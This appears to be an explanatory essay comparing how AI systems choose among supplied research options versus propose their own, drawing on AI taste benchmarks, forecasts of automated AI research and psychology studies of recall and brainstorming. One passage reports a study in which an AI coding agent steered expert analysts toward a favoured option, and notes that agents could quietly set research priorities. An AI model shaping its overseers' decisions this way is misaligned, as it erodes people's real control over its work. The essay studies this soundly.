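# Choosing good research options and proposing them unaided: how the two abilities differ

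## Choosing from a list and proposing from nothing

Research taste is the ability to judge, before anyone knows the outcome, which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists have long valued it in one another. *rTaste* (2026), a study of the experiments that AI agents propose, traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Hamming in 1986. AI researchers now try to measure it in language models because agents built on these models (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can already search the literature, write code, run experiments and draft the report. People still mostly decide what to work on.

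Evaluators can test a system's research taste by asking it to pick the best of several research directions or to come up with a good one itself. A system can do well at one of these tests and badly at the other, even though they look like the same test with and without a hint.

Suppose a team has trained a new language model, and it scores far below expectations on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own model, Claude, in research, gives a poor benchmark score as an example of the open-ended problems the company's researchers bring to Claude. The team could spend several days retraining a small copy of the model without the newest batch of training data, to see whether that batch caused the low score. Or someone could spend an afternoon reading fifty of the failed answers, to see whether the scoring script has been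 marking correct answers wrong because they came in an unexpected format. A moment like this, when more than one next step is open, is a decision point.

An evaluator can ask an AI system which of the two experiments is better, the hand check or the retraining run. The hand check is the sensible answer, since it takes little effort and a faulty script would spoil the retraining run as well. A reader with no background in machine learning can probably see this. The evaluator can instead describe the bad score and ask what the system would run next. Whoever wrote the two-option question had already thought of the scoring script, but a system facing the open question has to think of it unprompted. If it never suspects the script, it may spend a week on well-designed retraining runs.

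The two-option question is a forced choice, a test format in which the answer must be one of the options shown. The retraining run and the hand check are supplied options, candidate answers that the evaluator wrote or took from earlier work and that the system under test did not write. The open question calls for an unaided proposal, a research option that the system writes without seeing any candidate answers, though it may be given a problem or background reading.

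Studies define taste differently. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include interpreting results after an experiment ends. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers went on to publish, includes choosing what to read. The studies also differ in how they score taste, and this matters more. Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by what its experiments achieved when run. They point out that an earlier test, TASTE, scores against experts' preferences. *IdeaTaste* uses a research community's later output as the reference. So when a system chooses well on one test and proposes badly on another, part of the gap may come from the difference in scoring.

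### Degrees of help

"Unaided" is a matter of degree. An evaluator who withholds the options can still supply a great deal, and each step down this list takes something away:

1. The options. The system only has to pick or rank. Jaffe and Sherburn note that most dedicated tests of research judgment look back at finished work, in many cases by having a model rank completed papers.
2. The moment at which a decision is needed. Anthropic went through real research sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments at which a researcher was about to take a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. The models saw no options, but somebody with hindsight had picked out the place where thinking would pay. In a live project nobody does that.
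3. The problem and its metric. In *TasteVal* the model under test gets a fixed problem and a score to raise. It describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent, the same for every contestant, runs them on a single processor until 40 hours of computing or 120 hours of clock time run out. The model must notice for itself when a line of work has gone stale, though it never has to decide what success would mean.
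4. A paper to start from. The agents in *rTaste* read a recent paper and propose five "minimum viable experiments", which are inexpensive tests. The paper fixes the subject. Which question in it deserves a follow-up is up to the agent.
5. Only a topic. *IdeaTaste* freezes the literature of a research area at the end of 2025 and lets agents retrieve what they like from it and write proposals. Even here a person chose the area and assembled the library.

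At Anthropic, new employees get a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they get a goal ("Investigate why the network slows down under heavy load") and work out the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says that Claude handles underspecified problems well once a person has supplied the goal, but that it still has large gaps in its judgment about which goals to choose.

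Claims about autonomous research are hard to interpret without knowing how much help people gave. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude-powered agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, and they got much further than two human researchers had in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so whether the agents did the research themselves depends on whether choosing the problem and the metric counts as part of research.

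### Three abilities

A system working alone comes up with candidate experiments, if only implicitly, and picks one. How well it does depends on whether the candidates include a good experiment and whether it picks that one. A forced-choice test measures how well the system picks the best of the options somebody else wrote, not how well it proposes candidates or chooses among its own.

Suppose we rate experiments from 0 to 10 by how much they would teach the team. System A proposes five experiments worth 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9, and chooses the 4. System B proposes five worth 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4, and also chooses the 4. An observer who sees only the chosen experiments would rate the two systems equally. But A proposed an excellent experiment and passed it over, while B chose the best option from a weak list. Having a better judge, human or machine, choose from each list would more than double the value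 of A's result but wouldn't improve B's, because B needs better ideas.

Suppose both systems then take a forced-choice test in which the evaluator supplies a 9 and a 4. If B judges supplied options as well as it judges its own, it gets full marks, and the score badly overstates what B would do alone. If A repeats its mistake, it fails, although its own list holds a better experiment than anything B wrote. A's score may be a fair guide to how it would do alone, but it understates what A could contribute to a team in which somebody else chooses.

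Skill at choosing among supplied options may also not carry over to choosing among one's own. A system that wrongly attributes a problem to the newest training data will propose five experiments about training data, then judge them under the same mistaken assumption. If the real fault is in the scoring script, a list from someone else might include an experiment that checks it.

Studies have found agents somewhat like each system. The agents in *rTaste* were worse at judging their own proposals than at writing them, which puts them nearer to A. In *IdeaTaste*, more than 90,000 proposals fell well short of the human community's taste, more because of what the agents proposed than what they read. Deciding what to read is a choice among existing papers, so these agents look more like B, reasonably good at finding the directions a field was moving in but poor at turning a direction into a concrete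 approach. Neither comparison is exact. Finding the right literature takes less precise judgment than telling a good experiment from a bad one, and a measure based on published papers doesn't count good ideas that nobody in the field took up.

### Chance level

The chance level also has to be subtracted from a forced-choice score before the score is interpreted or compared with others. The chance level is the average score from blind guessing, which is 1/*k* with *k* options, or 50% with two and 25% with four.

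A common way to do this assumes that the system knows the answer to some share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score *s* is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*, which rearranges to

*p* = (*s* − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

For a score of 60% on a two-option test, *p* is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The system behaves as if it knew one answer in five and tossed a coin for the other four. The same score on a four-option test gives a *p* of about 47%. Real judgment is a matter of degree, so no system's questions divide neatly into known and unknown, but the formula gives a fair idea of how much of a score is luck.

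A system that is right 60% of the time when choosing between two options makes six good decisions in ten, compared with five from coin flips. The extra good decision is worth having if each decision takes a week of computing, but 60% accuracy is far too low to leave the system in charge of a project.

Luck affects scores more on small tests. A pure guesser scores 60% or more about 3% of the time on a hundred two-option questions, and about 10% of the time on fifty. An evaluator who tries a dozen models that are all guessing on a fifty-question test should therefore expect one of them to reach 60%. The highest achievable score is also uncertain, because even an excellent judge will fall short of 100% when the answer key records expert opinion and the experts disagree.

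Unaided proposals have no chance level like that of a forced-choice test, because there is no list to guess from and an experiment put together at random would almost always be worthless. In Anthropic's test of next steps, a judge model that had seen how each session ended compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion won 64% of the time. A score of 50% on that test means parity with the researcher, which would normally be much harder to reach than 50% by guessing between two options, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The 64% and the 20% measure much the same ability against choices of different quality, and neither is comparable with a forced-choice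 score.

### Why forecasts depend on the difference

Research taste is now an input to forecasts of how fast AI will automate AI research. *TastyBench*, another attempt to measure taste in language models, explains that it matters to these forecasts because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware, which multiplies the effect of computing power. It cites *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast, for the view that progress would soon run into hardware limits unless experiments were chosen better.

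Jaffe and Sherburn quantify this multiplier. If a human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model has twice the expert's experimental taste. Their best model scored 2.3. They then put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, the AI Futures Model, assuming that the result carries over to frontier research and that the recent trend continues. The probability of a "taste-only singularity", a runaway acceleration driven by improving taste, rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn themselves call the substitution naive. Because this one input moves the forecast by a year and a half, it matters which kind of taste it measures, and *TasteVal* measures experiments that the model proposed on a problem that people had supplied.

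A forecaster who used a forced-choice score instead would be assuming that somebody keeps supplying the options. If that somebody is human, the human limits how fast the research can go. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law here, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Such scores are tempting because they are easy to produce. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticizes forecasters for already relying on trends in what is easy to measure, when they care about how close AI is to doing AI research itself.

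There is, however, a decent argument for forced-choice tests. Anthropic reports that its employees, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue. When ideas are plentiful, the scarce skill is choosing among them, which is close to what a forced-choice test measures. The strength of this argument depends on how good the ideas are, because even the best judge can do very little with a long list of 3s and 4s.

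On the public evidence, agents do not yet set research agendas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. *rTaste* reports that METR, an independent evaluator, looked at agents inside four frontier laboratories and saw no sign that any laboratory let them control its research agenda or budget, though this does not establish that none did.

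Even so, AI has sped up the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI is doing research and development. It also quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. It is doubtful that the trend can simply continue. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports, among other quantities, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. That share could rise a lot while people still decide what the work is for.

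"People decide" may also claim more than it seems to. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent, which had been randomly assigned an option to favor. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence and each option was equally likely to be the favored one, agreement would average at most 50%, just as guessing would on a two-option test. People may well guard the choice of a research agenda more closely than the choice of a statistical method, which matters less. But a laboratory whose staff approve what an agent recommends could truthfully report that people set its priorities, even if the agent's taste had determined most of them.

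## Recognition, recall and hypothesis writing in people

Psychologists have compared choosing with producing for decades, mostly in memory experiments. They distinguish recognition, which is identifying the right item when it is shown, from recall, which is producing it when it isn't. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words. Later the experimenter either asks them to write down as many as they can, or mixes the words with new ones and asks which were on the list. The new words are called lures, which are wrong options shown with the right ones.

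Most people score higher on recognition tests than on recall tests, but they can fail to recognize words that they then recall. An experimenter can also make a recognition test much harder just by changing the lures. Recognition is therefore more than recall with a hint, and we can't assume that a forced-choice score for research ideas always overstates how well a system would do alone.

### Search and check

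The classic explanation for the higher recognition scores is the generate-and-recognize account, which Walter Kintsch put forward in 1970 and John Anderson and Gordon Bower in 1972. It holds that people recall words by searching long-term memory for candidates, then checking each one for evidence that it was on the list. In a recognition test, the experimenter supplies the candidates, so people only have to check them.

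*A propositional theory of recognition memory* (Anderson and Bower, 1974) describes how people check whether they studied a word in a particular list. Suppose a woman studied the word *dog* in a list while her stomach was gurgling, and the word made her picture a dog chasing a cat. She stores all three facts with her idea of a dog, and when *dog* appears in the test, she tries to retrieve them. If she remembers studying the word in this list, she is certain. If she retrieves only the gurgling, but knows that her stomach gurgled throughout this list, she can infer with less confidence that *dog* was on it. Anderson and Bower complain that other researchers had generally treated recognition as a fairly pure measure of memory strength, when much of it is inference from partial evidence.

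If the search and the check are separate, something that helps one could hurt the other. Anderson and Bower report that their 1972 experiments on free recall (recall without any cues) made the search more successful and the check less successful.

The best-known evidence comes from comparing common and rare words. *Bilingual Proficiency Effects on Word Recall and Recognition* describes the "word frequency paradox", in which people recall common words better than rare ones but recognize rare words better. In one experiment, from *Déjà vu experiences in healthy subjects are unrelated to laboratory tests*, about 200 people correctly recognized 88% of the rare words they had studied and 76% of the common ones. They also correctly rejected 79% of the rare words they had not studied and 69% of the common ones.

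The generate-and-recognize account explains well why people recall common words better but recognize rare words better. Common words come to mind easily, which helps the search. They make the check harder because, as *Recognition memory across the lifespan* explains, they feel familiar whether or not they were on the list, so people wrongly accept common words that were not on it. Rare words have fewer other associations and leave a more distinctive memory trace. Similarly, bilingual people tend to recall words better in their first language and recognize them better in their second.

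The recall finding in the paradox is less reliable than the recognition finding. Neath and Quinlan (2021), in *The item/order account of word frequency effects*, point out that people have recalled common words better than rare ones in some free recall experiments, equally well in others, and worse in others. This weakens the textbook claim that the advantage reverses between recognition and recall. It does less to weaken the argument against a single memory strength, which would have to make rare words easier on both kinds of test or on neither.

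### Recalling words after failing to recognize them

If the generate-and-recognize account is right, people should have no trouble recognizing any word they recall, because recall includes a recognition check that the word has already passed.

Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had gone through the list twice without a mistake. They could then supply the second word of any pair when given the first. When he tested whether they recognized the second words, they missed about 10% of them.

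Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson produced a much larger effect in 1973. Their experiment went as follows:

1. Participants studied a list of target words in capitals. Beside each target stood a weakly related cue word, as in *whisky* WATER. They had already practiced on two similar lists, so they expected to need the cues.
2. The experimenters gave them new words that were strongly related to the targets, such as *lake*, and asked them to write down the words that came to mind. Many of the words they wrote were targets, such as *water*.
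3. The experimenters asked them to look through what they had just written and circle any word that had been a target.
4. The experimenters gave back the original cues, such as *whisky*, and asked for the targets.

Participants circled only 24% of the targets that they had written down. With the original cues, they recalled 63% of the targets.

By the third step, participants had already written down the right word, but most of the time they did not pick it out. Similarly, System A in the previous section proposed an experiment worth 9 but chose one worth 4.

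The gap between 24% and 63% should be interpreted carefully because the recognition figure covers only the targets that a participant happened to write down. Participants also chose how many words to circle, so some of the misses may come from caution. Caution can't lower the score in a forced choice, because everyone has to answer.

Tulving and Thomson explained their result by encoding specificity. Lancaster University's *Encoding specificity* defines this as the hypothesis that people retrieve a memory better when information present at learning, including the context, is present again at retrieval. Someone who memorizes *tree* as part of *apple tree* will find it harder to recognize in *family tree*. In the experiment, participants had memorized *water* as something that goes with *whisky*. Seeing *whisky* reminded them of that memory, but seeing *water*, which they had written in response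 to *lake*, mostly did not.

The effect also occurs with names people learned outside the laboratory. In a 1978 experiment by Paul Muter, people marked which surnames on a list they recognized as famous and then answered questions about famous people. Some didn't mark *Cooper* but later recalled the name when given a cue such as "author of *The Last of the Mohicans*".

Anderson and Bower argued that such results did not refute their account, because people store memories with ideas, and one word can stand for several ideas. They cite an experiment by Leah Light and Linda Carter-Sobell in which people studied words in phrases, such as *jam* in *strawberry jam*. People recognized the word much better when the test phrase kept the same meaning than when it switched to *traffic jam*. Anderson and Bower also cite a partial repeat of Tulving and Thomson's work by Lynne Reder, Anderson and a colleague,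 which compared common words that have many senses with rare words, such as *rhinoceros*, that have only one. Changing the context badly hurt memory for the common words, but the effect on the rare words was far smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the trouble comes from the change of meaning rather than the change of context as such.

They did have to complicate their model. In the revised version, recall involves searching for an idea, checking it and then finding the word for it. This last step fails when a name is on the tip of one's tongue. Recognition involves getting from the word to the right idea before checking it. So recognition also has a retrieval step, which can fail even when the word is in plain view.

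On either explanation, showing people an option does not guarantee that they will use what they know to judge it. An engineer may remember that a scoring script once rejected correct answers because of stray punctuation. She thinks of the script at once when asked what could make a good model score badly. But if she is shown the option "manual review of a sample of outputs", she may take it for routine quality control and choose a retraining run instead. Her forced-choice score would then understate her judgment, and a better-worded option would have raised the score.

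### How lures set the difficulty

Someone may recall without help that a friend drives a small red car, and still fail to pick out that car from a row of small red cars. Picking it out requires details that weren't needed for the recall question, where a rough answer was enough.

*A combinatorial set of 3,125 cartoon characters based on five attributes* tested how similar lures affect a forced choice between two options. Ninety-nine adults looked at 15 cartoon creatures for four seconds each, then saw each creature next to a lure. They picked the creature they had seen 73% of the time when the lure was relatively dissimilar and 68% when it was similar. With the previous section's correction for guessing, those scores become 46% and 36%. The difference is modest, but even the dissimilar lures showed the same animal as the target and shared another of its five features. In a small trial with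 21 schoolchildren, who had met the creatures in a story, the scores were 96% and 90%.

Larger differences between lures have larger effects. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* lists three common tests that use similar lures on purpose. One of them is the Mnemonic Similarity Task, in which people label each item as old, similar to an old one, or new. *Neural substrates of mnemonic discrimination* gave it to 34 people and measured how well they told studied items from lures by a statistic called *d*′ ("d-prime"):

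*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of studied items that a person accepts as old, *F* is the share of lures that the person wrongly accepts as old, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 means that the person can't tell studied items from lures. The participants' average *d*′ was 1.57 with dissimilar lures and 0.68 with similar ones.

Under signal detection theory, the mathematics behind *d*′, a person with a given *d*′ should pick the right one of two items in a forced choice with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy would be about 87% with the dissimilar lures and 68% with the similar ones. The people and their memories are the same in both cases, so the 19-point difference comes entirely from the lures.

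In *Image memorability depends on interference in memory*, people tested immediately also found less similar lures easier to reject, but mainly for memorable images. Someone who remembers almost nothing of the original picture has little to compare a lure with, however different it is.

Evaluators also can't be sure how similar a lure will seem to the person taking the test. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) note that similarity between a target and a lure probably has many dimensions, some unknown, and likely varies from person to person. This matters for tests of research taste because somebody has to write or find the weaker options. A lure that an expert considers hopeless may look excellent to a system that lacks one piece of background knowledge, and one that the expert considers subtle may contain a giveaway, such as a vaguer description. A score of 70% could come from mediocre judgment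 on easy pairs or very good judgment on hard ones, and the evaluator can only roughly tell which from their own sense of how hard the pairs were.

### Where the comparison with memory stops

People in a memory test have seen the target word before, so a good enough cue will often bring it back. Finding a good research idea is a different kind of task because the idea may never have occurred to anyone. Researchers who need a new experiment have to put it together from parts, and there may be no cue that would lead them to it.

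The check is also different. People in a memory experiment judge whether they saw a word before, and the experimenter knows the answer. Researchers weighing up an experiment have to predict what would happen if somebody ran it, using facts that bear on the result only indirectly, and the evaluator may not know the answer either. Anderson and Bower's picture of a person reasoning from a gurgling stomach to a probable answer is closer to this than reading off a memory's strength, though the conclusion is still about the past.

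In a memory test, familiarity is evidence that an item is right, but in research it may mislead. An experiment can feel familiar because it is a sound standard method or because many people have already tried it and learned what there was to learn. The exception is a test built from published work that the person or system has already read about, where choosing the better option may simply be a matter of remembering it.

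The size of the gap between recognition and recall in memory experiments can't be used to correct a score for research taste. But the distinction between searching for an answer and checking it seems to apply to research too, because people have to think of an idea before they can choose it. Tasks that involve nothing to remember are a better way to study how much searching and checking depend on the same abilities.

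### Writing hypotheses and choosing them

In the 1970s Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE, an exam for graduate school admission, studied a test called Formulating Hypotheses. Each item described a finding and asked for hypotheses to explain it. To invent an example, an item might say that towns which put up more street lamps had fewer burglaries the next year. One student might suggest that burglars avoid well-lit streets, and another that towns with money for lamps had also hired more police. Students wrote their own hypotheses in the free-response version and chose from supplied ones in the machine-scorable version.

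Carlson, Frederiksen and Ward (1978), in *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine Scorable Versions of a Test*, gave 172 final-year psychology students who planned to go to graduate school six free-response items and then eight machine-scorable ones. The researchers scored the quality of the hypotheses, their number, and the number that were unusual or "creative". Ward, Frederiksen and Carlson (1980) published the work in a journal as *Construct Validity of Free-Response and Machine-Scorable Forms of a Test*.

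The researchers first asked whether the two versions measured the same thing. A plain correlation between them can't settle this, because both scores contain random error, and error lowers a correlation even when the underlying ability is identical. The usual remedy is to divide the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

*r*(corrected) = *r*(*x*,*y*) / √(*r*(*x*,*x*) · *r*(*y*,*y*)).

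A test's reliability is roughly how well it would correlate with a repeat of itself. If two versions correlated at 0.40 and had reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.70, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be 0.40/√(0.60 × 0.70), or about 0.62. If the two versions measured exactly the same ability, the corrected correlation would be close to 1.

Even after this correction, the correlations were too low for Carlson and colleagues to treat the two versions as equivalent. The correlation was lowest for the number of hypotheses. The researchers also compared the scores with separate tests of eight cognitive abilities. Quality scores from both versions, like GRE scores, correlated with reasoning, mental flexibility and knowledge of psychology. Only the number of hypotheses that students wrote themselves correlated with divergent production, the ability to come up with many different answers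 to an open question. Carlson and colleagues concluded that the free-response version would add something new to what the GRE already measured, but the machine-scorable version would add little.

This is the most direct evidence from people on how choosing relates to proposing. Students drew on much the same abilities to choose good hypotheses as to write good ones, so a score for choosing may be a reasonable guide to the quality of the hypotheses someone writes. It is a poor guide to how many they will write, which matters a great deal for anyone working alone, because the hypotheses they write make up their candidate pool, the set of options they choose from.

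On the machine-scorable version, the number of hypotheses is how many of the supplied ones a student selects, which probably depends more on the student's standards than on imagination. A low correlation between that number and the number of hypotheses written from scratch was therefore almost inevitable. Writing many hypotheses isn't purely a sign of ability either. Students who wrote more also tended to score higher on a personality factor that the researchers labeled maladjustment, or anxiety.

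Norman Frederiksen, one of the three researchers, concluded more broadly in *The Real Test Bias* (1981) that format makes little difference in tests of basic skills but does matter for complex tasks that involve problem solving. Multiple-choice tests had nonetheless almost replaced tests with written answers because they cost less, and he worried that schools would stop teaching whatever the cheaper tests left out. Cost remained a problem for Formulating Hypotheses itself, and Carlson and Ward (1988), in *A New Look at Formulating Hypotheses Items*, were still looking for ways to have a computer deliver and score the items.

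Other comparisons have found less of a difference. In 1991, Randy Bennett and colleagues compared multiple-choice and open-ended questions in computer science and found that both measured analytic thinking in much the same way. On some school achievement tests, the multiple-choice part correlated better with the open-ended part than the open-ended part did with itself, possibly because people who grade by hand are inconsistent. If graders also disagree about how good a research proposal is, a weak correlation between a system's choices and its proposals may reflect that disagreement more than a difference between the system's two abilities.

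### Medical examinations with and without a list

Doctors usually have to come up with a diagnosis unaided, so medical schools have a practical reason to compare questions that list possible answers ("objective" questions) with questions that make candidates write their own. In 1979 David Newble and colleagues did so with questions on the clinical work of a hospital intern. In every setting, candidates scored significantly higher when the answers were listed.

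The gap was wider for junior and less competent students than for competent doctors. Newble's team attributed it mainly to cueing, in which the listed answers remind candidates of something they would not otherwise have thought of. For example, a student may not think of an underactive thyroid when a patient is tired, cold and has gained weight, but remember that the symptoms fit when the diagnosis is on a list. The team judged that multiple-choice questions overestimated candidates' ability, and they recommended that free-response questions make up most of the written final examination.

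Guessing alone would produce the same pattern, though. If each question lists five answers and candidates guess whenever they don't know, then by the formula in the previous section a student who knows 40% of the answers scores 0.4 + 0.6/5, or 52%, and a doctor who knows 80% scores 84%. The student gains twelve points and the doctor only four, even if the list reminds neither of them of an answer. Correcting for chance removes the gain from guessing but not the gain from reminders, which somebody working alone wouldn't have.

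If the same pattern holds for research taste, a forced-choice test would inflate the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones, making the two look more alike. In the example, the doctor and the student differ by 40 points in knowledge but only 32 in score. A system that improved from the student's level to the doctor's would also gain only 32 points, so the test would overstate its ability at every stage and understate its improvement.

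The examinations differ from research because the right diagnosis is in the textbooks and candidates have probably studied it, so the list reminds them of something they already know. A supplied research option, however, can contain an idea that the system had no way of retrieving, in which case the benefit of the list could be larger than any found in medical students. Experiments on language models are a better guide to how much a list helps them.

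### Choosing among one's own ideas

People who work alone must also judge what they have produced. Studies of brainstorming, which the advertising agent Alex Osborn popularized in the 1950s, give some idea of how well they do this. Osborn reasoned that the more ideas people produce, the more good ones they will have. If each idea independently has a one in fifty chance of being excellent, twenty ideas will include at least one excellent idea about 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰), and a hundred ideas will do so about 87% of the time.

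An excellent idea is useful only if somebody picks it. If 2% of ideas are excellent, a person who picks at random will choose an excellent one 2% of the time, whether there are twenty ideas or a hundred. Selection advantage is how much better the chosen option is than the average of its candidate pool, and writing more ideas helps only if this advantage is above zero.

Rietzschel measured this in an experiment reported in *From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005) and *Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006). Students at the University of Amsterdam thought of ways to improve teaching in their psychology department and then selected the four best. They worked in groups of three. In some groups the students talked to each other, and in others they worked in separate rooms and Rietzschel combined their ideas afterward. A trained rater who did not know which groups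 the ideas came from scored each idea from 1 to 5 for originality and from 1 to 5 for feasibility.

The analysis covered 42 groups. Students who worked separately produced about 57 ideas per group, compared with 27 for those who talked. They also produced more good ideas (13 compared with 4), defined as ideas that scored above average on both originality and feasibility. Yet the ideas they selected were no better than those the talking groups selected. Across all the groups, the selected ideas were not significantly better than the average available idea. The talking groups chose ideas that were slightly more original than their average (1.55 compared with 1.40) and slightly less feasible (3.77 compared with 3.94), but neither difference was statistically significant. Rietzschel concluded that the students would have done about as well by picking ideas at random.

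The correlations fit this. The number of good ideas in a group barely correlated with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of its selection, though groups with more good ideas should make better selections if people can spot them. The average quality of a group's ideas did correlate with the originality (0.32) and feasibility (0.41) of its selection, as one would expect if the students were more or less picking at random from their lists.

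The students may have been selecting ideas by criteria other than originality and feasibility. Nobody had told them to use those two, and video recordings showed many of the talking groups discussing complaints about particular courses and teachers. A student who wants a bad course fixed has good reason to select an unoriginal idea that would fix it, so the selections may have been excellent by the students' own standards.

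Rietzschel tested this in a second study, with 30 new students. Each student selected the best four ideas from a list that another student had written. Half were told to judge by originality and feasibility, and they reported relying on originality much more than the others did (3.8 against 1.7 on a five-point scale). Still, neither group's selections were better than the average of the lists. Both groups also said they had selected ideas they wanted to see put into practice, so the instruction had added new criteria without replacing the old ones. With only 30 people, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

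In the second study, students judged a stranger's ideas no better than their own, so choosing from a supplied list was no easier for them. Attachment to their own ideas, or the blind spots behind them, therefore doesn't seem to have been the main problem. They seem to have been weak at judging ideas of this kind at all, and a forced-choice test would probably have revealed that weakness. The agents in *rTaste*, which judged their own experiments less well than they wrote them, may have a similar one.

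Other experiments have had mixed results. Rietzschel describes one by Vicky Putman and Paul Paulus in which students generated ideas separately and then met to select from the combined list. Their selections were more original than those of students who had worked together throughout, so having more ideas to choose from helped in this case. In a similar experiment by Corinne Faure, the students who worked separately again had more ideas and more original ones, but their selections were no better.

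*Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, a later work by the same researchers (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014), reports that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones. A summary from the University of Groningen adds that they tend to set original ideas aside. The 2005 experiment showed no such preference, so it may depend on the problem. Where the preference exists, it differs from random choice in that it does more harm when the list is better, since people who write more original ideas also discard more of them. A forced-choice test would detect it only if it paired an original option with a safe one and the original option was better.

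The Amsterdam students who had talked produced a third as many good ideas as those who had worked separately, yet they were more satisfied with the ideas they selected. They rated their satisfaction at 7.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.6 for the others.

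## When a language model disagrees with its own answers

People usually remember the answers they wrote, so it is hard to test whether they would approve of one if they were seeing it for the first time. A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it, so researchers can have a model write an answer in one conversation and judge the same answer in another.

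In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked "what is 7+8", but "False" when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce generator-validator inconsistency, a mismatch between the answers a language model tends to write and the answers it judges correct. The generator is the model when it writes, and the validator is the same model when it judges.

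A forced-choice test of research taste measures a language model as a validator, while an unaided proposal comes from the model as a generator. If the model's answers in the two roles always agreed, a score for one role would also measure the other.

### Approving its own answers

The obvious test of consistency, asking a model for an answer and then asking whether that answer is correct, would give a score of 100% to a model that always answers yes. Li and colleagues guard against this in two ways. On some tasks, they ask the generator (the model producing answers) at random for a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the validator (the same model checking them) has to approve the right ones and reject the wrong ones. On other tasks, they show the validator two options in random order and ask it to pick the one the generator produced as the better one. Guessing scores 50% on both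 kinds of task.

Two of the six tasks were arithmetic. One was plain addition and subtraction, and the other was a puzzle in which the model changes one number in a sum to reach a new total. For example, given 4×19 + 3×11 = 109, it can reach 52 by changing the 4 to a 1. The other four tasks were answering trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, replying harmlessly to harmful questions, and keeping to an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it.

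In June 2023, GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, while Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, scored 60%. GPT-4's average leaves out the harmful questions, to which OpenAI's models gave only stock replies. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia, 62% on the number puzzle and 52% on the persona task, the last of which is hardly better than guessing. Correcting for guessing, as in the first section, lowers its overall score from 76% to 52%.

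Li and colleagues then tried to remove the inconsistency by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). They had Alpaca-30B write and judge answers, kept only the cases where the answer and judgment agreed, trained the model on those, and repeated the process. Consistency rose from 60% to 93% after two rounds. About five points of that came from letting the model reason step by step on arithmetic, which it could do before fine-tuning. Training on all the cases, including the disagreements, did not help. The model's written answers also improved by an average of 16%, and its judgments by 6.3%.

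A model can become more accurate without an answer key by training on the answers it approves. Suppose it writes a right answer 60% of the time and judges any answer, right or wrong, correctly 70% of the time. Out of a hundred answers, it approves 42 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 78% of the answers it trains on are right. This works only if the model catches some of its own mistakes. A model that attributes every poor benchmark score to the training data, and approves every proposal that does the same, would learn to do so more often.

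### Comparing every candidate

The measure used by Li and colleagues covers only answers that a model writes. It misses good answers that the model would approve but rarely writes, and in research those may be the most valuable.

In *RankAlign* (2025), Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues use a stricter definition that covers them. They found that Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a low probability as an ending for "A poodle is a kind of". It also made the opposite error, giving "fruit" as its most likely ending for "Olives are a kind of" but answering "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

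Each candidate answer gets two scores. The generator's score is the log-odds of writing the answer, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the model starts its reply with that answer. The validator's score is log(*P*(Yes)/*P*(No)), where *P*(Yes) and *P*(No) are the probabilities that the model replies "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer is correct. Consistency is the correlation between the two scores over all the candidates. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

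Suppose a model has to name a noble gas, and we look at four candidate answers. The probabilities are invented. The logarithms are base 10, but the choice of base doesn't affect a correlation.

| Candidate | Probability of writing it | Log-odds of writing it | Probability of "Yes" | Log-odds of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | 0.40 | −0.18 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| Xenon | 0.05 | −1.28 | 0.98 | 1.69 |
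| Oxygen (wrong) | 0.002 | −2.70 | 0.02 | −1.69 |
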